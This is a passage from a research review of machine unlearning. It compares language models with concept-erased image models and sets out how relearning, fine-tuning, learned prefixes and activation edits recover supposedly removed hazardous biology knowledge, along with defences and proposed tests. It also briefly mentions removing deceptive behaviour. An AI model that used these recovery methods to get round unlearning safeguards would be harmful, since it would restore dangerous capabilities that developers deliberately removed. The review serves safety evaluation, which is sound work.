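*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies the same amount of relearning to every unlearned model it tests, across four base models. Relearning reversed the most unlearning in the methods that had looked best beforehand. On Zephyr-7B, RMU and RSV had pushed accuracy close to chance, and relearning raised it by 28 and 27 percentage points. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing. In one case where unlearning had severely damaged the whole model, relearning partly restored its general abilities but not the forgotten facts. A rise in score after fine-tuning can therefore reflect repaired general abilities as well as recovered knowledge.

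A relearning test can also teach the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled this out by splitting the forgotten facts into independent groups. They fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157 others that could not be inferred from the first set. One collection held the years of twentieth-century events, where learning when one treaty was signed does not tell a model the date of an unrelated election.

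The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The measure was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, after both models had the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods. Guessing keeps the ratio well above zero, though. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of 36%. A ratio of 88% then means a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

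The result was different for invented birthdays that the team had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Much of this knowledge still came back after RMU, but the ratio stayed below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen any birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so little of the knowledge can have survived those two methods. Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. This weakens robustness claims based on TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors.

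Deeb and Roger also checked whether their attack could find knowledge they knew the model had. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. Planted backdoors can provide the same kind of positive control for image models.

#### How related the training text must be

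In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs did not answer the test questions. They removed the options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 rate the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent with a LoRA adapter reduced the score to 1.67, and fine-tuning on the benign text raised it to 5.2. NPO reduced it to 1, and the same text raised it to 5.08. Relevant answers receive higher ratings, so some of the rise may come from the model writing sentences again after producing gibberish.

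A small experiment suggests that loosely related text can bring back what a model has forgotten because relearning one item also restores others strongly associated with it. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which two names appeared side by side, made it forget them, and then retrained it on text containing only the first name. After the longest retraining, the model completed the pair every time if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

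Researchers disagree about whether completely unrelated text is enough to restore erased knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model to 61.6% with ten examples they call unrelated, but these came from WMDP's retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests variants of representation misdirection, reports full recovery from a few related examples and none from irrelevant ones. It also found that training on one WMDP domain restored knowledge of the other. Since biology papers don't teach cybersecurity, the training must have undone a block common to both.

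*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to sentence structure rather than topic. If the forget set repeats a few sentence patterns, the model may learn to suppress those patterns, and harmless text that shares them can then undo the suppression. Varying the wording during unlearning reduced relearning in the paper's experiments.

#### How little training is needed

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under 11 attacks. Tampering covers fine-tuning, pruning, and changes to embeddings or activations. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The team included developers of ELM and RepNoise, so those two methods were not tested only by competitors. The table shows biology scores for six of the methods.

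| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking trains the model's activations on harmful text to point in a direction unrelated to their original one. ELM kept the model fluent and resisted prompts fairly well, but tampering restored the full original score. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points, and so small an update is very unlikely to have taught the model that much biology.

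Most of these methods would have looked safe if tested only with prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models that the team trained or downloaded, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning as a cautious test even for models that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

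### Methods built to withstand fine-tuning

TAR and RepNoise were early attempts to make fine-tuning fail. Che and colleagues' attacks recovered little from the model trained with TAR, but that model had trouble writing fluent text even before the attacks. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise by trying many more training settings. The model then scored as well as the original did after the same training.

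Several newer defences reduce recovery without preventing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component called MCU to existing methods and tests it with Deeb and Roger's attack. The models it compares start with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning, which makes the comparison fairer than most. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage called UMU after RMU and other methods. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removes a behaviour instead of knowledge, and simulates the attack during training to make the removal harder to reverse.

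| Defence | Fine-tuning it faced | Result | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Up to 16 steps | Held at 36%, but with poor fluency | Che and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Related facts, many settings | Full recovery | Deeb and Roger |
| MCU | Independent facts | Less recovery than without it | Its developers |
| UMU | Forgotten and unrelated texts | Less recovery than without it | Its developers |
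| FRP (*Distance Is Not Enough*) | Forgotten and retained texts | Least recovery of the methods compared, but the knowledge returned with more training | Its developers |
| Hardened removal of deception | 10 examples | Deception in at most 11% of answers | Its developers |
| The same | 25 examples | Deception in 83–86% of answers on one model, about half the unhardened rate on the other | Its developers |

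The teams that built the newer defences also tested them, and such tests are easy to make too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* shows how much the results depend on the attacker's training algorithm. With one common algorithm, no method lost anything, including a comparison model that had never learned the facts. With another, the attack ruined every model. Only a third showed differences between the methods, and a team that used only the first might have called them all robust.

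*TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks, including harmless and malicious fine-tuning, and measures both harmful behaviour and general ability afterwards.

### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained language models from scratch on data with the unwanted biology filtered out. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Research on erased image models has no such pair at full scale.

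The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

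The team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, to avoid rewarding guesswork. They also built a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, with no visible loss of performance on unrelated subjects. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the forget set. They resisted this far better than the models protected after training, and the team reports more than a tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, which had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

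Unlearned models recovered quickly under relearning attacks mostly because the knowledge was still there. If a few steps of training on biology papers were enough to teach the subject, the filtered models would have learned it quickly too, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect because Che and colleagues attacked a different and more capable model. But fine-tuning undid circuit breaking in both studies, and O'Brien and colleagues had applied it to the unfiltered counterpart of their own filtered models.

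The results have limits. The attack used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06% of the number used to pretrain each model, and a richer attacker could train for longer. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full biology test, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would for a current commercial model. The filter's key terms also came from the papers that accompany the test, and a filter for a less well-documented subject might miss more.

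Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the team put a relevant abstract before each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. Training on deliberately false biology documents did not help either, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

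As with most of the successes above, the developers ran these tests themselves, though for longer than any earlier study in their comparison. They have released the filtered and unfiltered models, so other teams can run their own attacks on both.

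## How far the image results apply to language models

Erasing a concept from an image model after training has mostly blocked the usual ways of prompting for it and left much of the model's ability to draw it. By analogy, unlearning a subject after training probably leaves much of the knowledge about it in a language model. For methods that researchers have already attacked, such as RMU and ELM, the attacks on language models are better evidence than the analogy. The analogy is useful for a new method that has good test scores but has not yet been attacked.

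The claim that an attacker can bring erased knowledge back (recoverability) needs separate support from the claim that the model had it all along (retention). For image models, concept resurgence supports both claims, while learned words and fine-tuning on the concept mainly support recoverability.

### What the two fields share

The closest link is the training objective. ESD divides the probability of an image x by P(c|x)^η, where c is the concept. In the ELM paper, Gandikota and colleagues treat the opening words of a text as a label c for whatever follows, and write the adjusted probability of the text as proportional to

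P(x) · [P(x|c) / P(x)]^η

The fraction is proportional to P(c|x) by Bayes' rule, so a negative η gives ESD's formula. ELM adds the contrast between a novice and an expert.

ELM is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the inference. It appeared in 2024, after Concept Inversion had recovered concepts from ESD models. Gandikota and colleagues nevertheless reported that ELM strongly resisted adversarial attacks, which they tested by searching for adversarial prompts. In a later comparison by Che and colleagues, tampering restored the ELM model's full biology score.

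Other methods match more loosely. Gradient ascent is the same procedure in both fields and causes similar collateral damage. Concept ablation trains an image model to produce an ordinary cat when prompted with "Grumpy Cat", much as some unlearning methods train a language model to give wrong answers. RMU's noise has no counterpart among the main image methods, so the image results are a weaker guide to RMU.

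Many methods in both fields also change only a small part of the network. UCE and ESD-x edit the cross-attention layers, and ELM trains a small adapter on the early layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning undoes it. UCE's edit is among the most confined, yet it resisted fine-tuning better than most methods that changed more of the network.

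Developers in both fields have often tested on the kind of prompt they trained on. The method in *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses language models to write varied contexts for each concept, so that the erasure doesn't depend on a single keyword. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, varying the wording during unlearning made it harder to restore the unlearned material by retraining. If varying the training inputs helps in both fields, developers in both have probably trained on too narrow a set.

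Learned vectors, searched tokens, changed activations and fine-tuning have each recovered knowledge from unlearned language models, as they have from concept-erased image models. The published evidence in both fields is probably biased towards successful recovery, though, because failed attacks give researchers less to publish.

### Published views of the comparison

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, treat unlearning in text, images and audio as one problem. They argue that surveys organised by type of output miss what the cases have in common: someone specifies what the model should stop producing and what it should keep, and a method then changes the distribution of its outputs. A paraphrased question and a change of image style both test how far the suppression reaches. This framework makes results from image and language models easier to compare, but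 it does not alone give a reason to expect them to agree. Another general survey, *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024), keeps diffusion models and language models as separate domains.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, come closest to extending the image results to language models. They discuss open text, image and video models together, and say that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Their second claim concerns only recoverability. They expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make harmful fine-tuning laborious.

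Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* without relying on attacks. They reserve "removal" for methods that keep the data out of training or come provably close to that. They class most unlearning in generative image and text models as output suppression, because it makes unwanted outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the data no longer influences the model. This classification is based on a method's aim, so it can't settle how the method changes the weights. For example, gradient ascent also targets outputs, yet it seems to have destroyed much of the image models' ability to draw the concept.

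Bogen and colleagues also warn against general claims about a method, since one that suits a privacy request may be useless for a copyright dispute. They want researchers to evaluate each method against a specific legal regime. Their concern is with law rather than types of model, but it also applies to treating a result about painters' styles in image models as evidence about weapons knowledge in language models.

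Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, report that after unlearning, language models may invent answers, while image models may produce odd shapes and colours or fail to forget concepts with ambiguous names. None of these authors argues that knowledge is harder to recover from language models than from image models. They disagree mainly about how much the two fields have in common.

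### Where the two kinds of model differ

#### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion processes text in separate components, its encoder and cross-attention layers. Methods such as UCE and ESD-x edit only these components, and a learned word or a partly denoised image can get around the edits. A language model has no such separation, because the layers that process a question also hold the answer. Knowledge erased from a language model should therefore be harder to recover with a prompt or a learned vector than the UCE and ESD-x results suggest.

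ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, is a better guide to language models. It resisted learned words better than UCE did, but it was less resistant to fine-tuning. If language models behave like ESD-u, unlearning should withstand prompts better than it withstands fine-tuning, as Che and colleagues found.

Some erasure methods for language models themselves create a way to recover the erased topic. RMU, for example, uses noise to block the topic at one layer, and removing one direction per layer was enough to restore the original score. The results for UCE and ESD-x may be the better guide to such methods.

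The text encoder also explains why one method that often works on language models fails on image models. Language models can often follow an instruction to disregard something. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked image models to forget Van Gogh and then to draw him, and the models still drew him. The team measured the similarity between each prompt's embedding and the concept's, where 1 means the same direction. Across ten concepts, adding the instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average, while deleting the concept's words lowered it by 0.241. The instruction also hardly changed the concept's share of cross-attention. The team limits its conclusion to models with CLIP-style encoders.

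This result has little bearing on the inference. A language model that follows the instruction still retains everything it learned about Van Gogh, so the experiment shows only that one way of hiding an output doesn't work on image models.

#### Styles and technical knowledge

A learned vector or a short fine-tuning run may supply much of a painter's style to a model that lacks it. Technical knowledge has too many linked parts for a single vector or a handful of examples to supply. It is therefore easier to prove that a language model has retained erased knowledge than that an image model has retained an erased style.

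Genuine removal should also last longer for a broad subject. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data has given durable protection when it covered an entire field of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for niche scientific topics. A painter's style is more like a niche topic, since even a model that had truly lost it could relearn it from a few pictures. The image results therefore can't show how long genuine removal of a broad subject would last. Filtering doesn't always work even for broad subjects, though. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and they don't know whether larger models need more thorough filters.

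#### Pictures and correct answers

A high recovery rate for images may overstate how much usable knowledge the same kind of attack would recover from a language model. A picture with the wrong number of windows can still clearly show a church, but a recovered answer has to be correct. If an attack restores a ten-step repair procedure and each step is independently correct 90% of the time, the whole procedure is correct only about 35% of the time. Łucki and colleagues, for instance, found prefixes that restored normal conversation, but the answers were often wrong.

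Unlearning is also harder to judge in language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that CLIP can help check whether a picture matches its prompt, while text answers remain difficult to check. They also object to counting a false answer as successful forgetting, citing a Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter that described him as a British actor, writer and director. An image model that draws an ordinary painting instead of a Van Gogh doesn't mislead its user in this way.

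#### One small model from 2022

Most of the image evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so some of the weaknesses found could be specific to that model. This is less of a concern now that fine-tuning attacks have also worked on FLUX.1-dev.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested thirteen erasure methods for damage to neighbouring concepts, such as donkeys when the target is horses. None combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbours. STEREO nearly eliminated the target under indirect prompts but reduced the generation of neighbours by more than 75%. Sparse methods that act during image generation preserved the neighbours, but the target still appeared.

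"Recovering Erased Concepts from Concept-Erased Diffusion Models" defines concepts as regions in a network's activations and proves that robust erasure must do a minimum amount of damage that grows linearly with the overlap between the target and other concepts. Damage scaled the same way on SDXL, and in FLUX models it was also concentrated on neighbouring concepts. The definition could apply to language models, where Gandikota and colleagues also found that changing one concept can affect related ones. A similar tradeoff is therefore likely for text, although the paper's experiments cover only image models.

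A language model's size may affect how successful unlearning looks. ELM reduced the biology score of Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7% to 32.7%, and that of Llama-3-70B from 82.4% to 32.1%. It also didn't need the extra training on these models that kept smaller ones fluent. The image results can't show whether recovery gets easier or harder as language models grow. The published attacks on language models don't show this either, because most used models with seven or eight billion weights.

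#### Reasoning towards a removed fact

A language model may be able to work out a fact it has lost. Bogen and colleagues note that high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be excessive. Users can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they gave their filtered models a relevant abstract.

Image models have a simpler version of this ability. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It could still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse because its training data included personal photographs in which he appeared.

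Reasoning makes recovery more likely than the image results suggest, but it also means that a correct answer is weaker evidence of retention, because the model may have inferred the answer rather than remembered it. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing facts that the model could not infer from the others. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't allow open-ended reasoning, so a low score doesn't rule out recovery by that route.

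### What to expect of a new method

The image results give reason to expect that a new unlearning method's score on ordinary questions will be weak evidence of whether the removed knowledge can be recovered. All seven methods in Lu and colleagues' tests looked successful when the prompt simply named the concept. The results also suggest that resistance to one kind of attack won't guarantee resistance to another, and that fine-tuning will probably recover more than prompts do. A method that resists every attack has probably also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects.

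The image results don't predict how many training steps it will take to recover erased knowledge from a language model, or whether the recovered text will be accurate enough to use. They also can't show that a particular unlearning method will fail, especially one like RMU that works differently from the image methods.

The image results are most useful for choosing tests for language models. Feng and colleagues define the basic risk as the average rate at which the unwanted content appears under ordinary prompts, and the robust risk as the highest rate across a stated set of ways to change the prompts. Suppose a model reveals the content for 2% of ordinary prompts, 5% of paraphrases and 60% of prompts with a learned prefix. Its robust risk is 60%, but a developer who never tried the prefix would report 5%. The image results can help developers decide which prompt changes to include and which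 tests to run besides prompting.

| Test | Image result behind it | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask indirectly | ESD models trained to forget paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower" still drew it by name in 38 of 100 images | Paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that need several steps |
| Try many times | Random tokens raised ESD's failure rate from 20% to 58% | Sample many answers to each question from both the original and the unlearned model |
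| Learn a single vector or prefix | Concept Inversion recovered styles from all five weight-editing methods it was tried on | Train it on some questions and score it on others |
| Hand over unfinished work | UCE completed 42.7% of the original model's 5-step sketches | The original model begins an explanation and the unlearned model continues it |
| Fine-tune on harmless material | Erased celebrities returned in 95% of ESD's images | Use texts at several distances from the subject, and several training algorithms |
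| Relearn part of the subject | Fine-tuning on ten celebrities brought back a hundred others | Train on some of the facts and test on others that do not follow from them |
| Plant something known | Backdoors survived erasure | Teach the model invented facts, hide them, and check that the attack finds them |
| Check the neighbours | STEREO cut neighbouring concepts by more than 75% | Test closely related harmless subjects as well as general knowledge |

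The unfinished-work test needs the control that the image version lacked, a model that never learned the subject and receives the same openings.

Developers should also use a test drawn from the language-model results and check whether the model can use the removed facts when they are in the prompt. If it can, unlearning offers no protection against users who already have a relevant document.

For a model with downloadable weights, Casper and colleagues' view implies that no method will pass the fine-tuning tests outright. A developer can instead report how many examples and training steps it takes to restore the original score, and how many a comparable model that was never trained on the material needs to reach the same score. O'Brien and colleagues have released models that make this comparison possible for biology.
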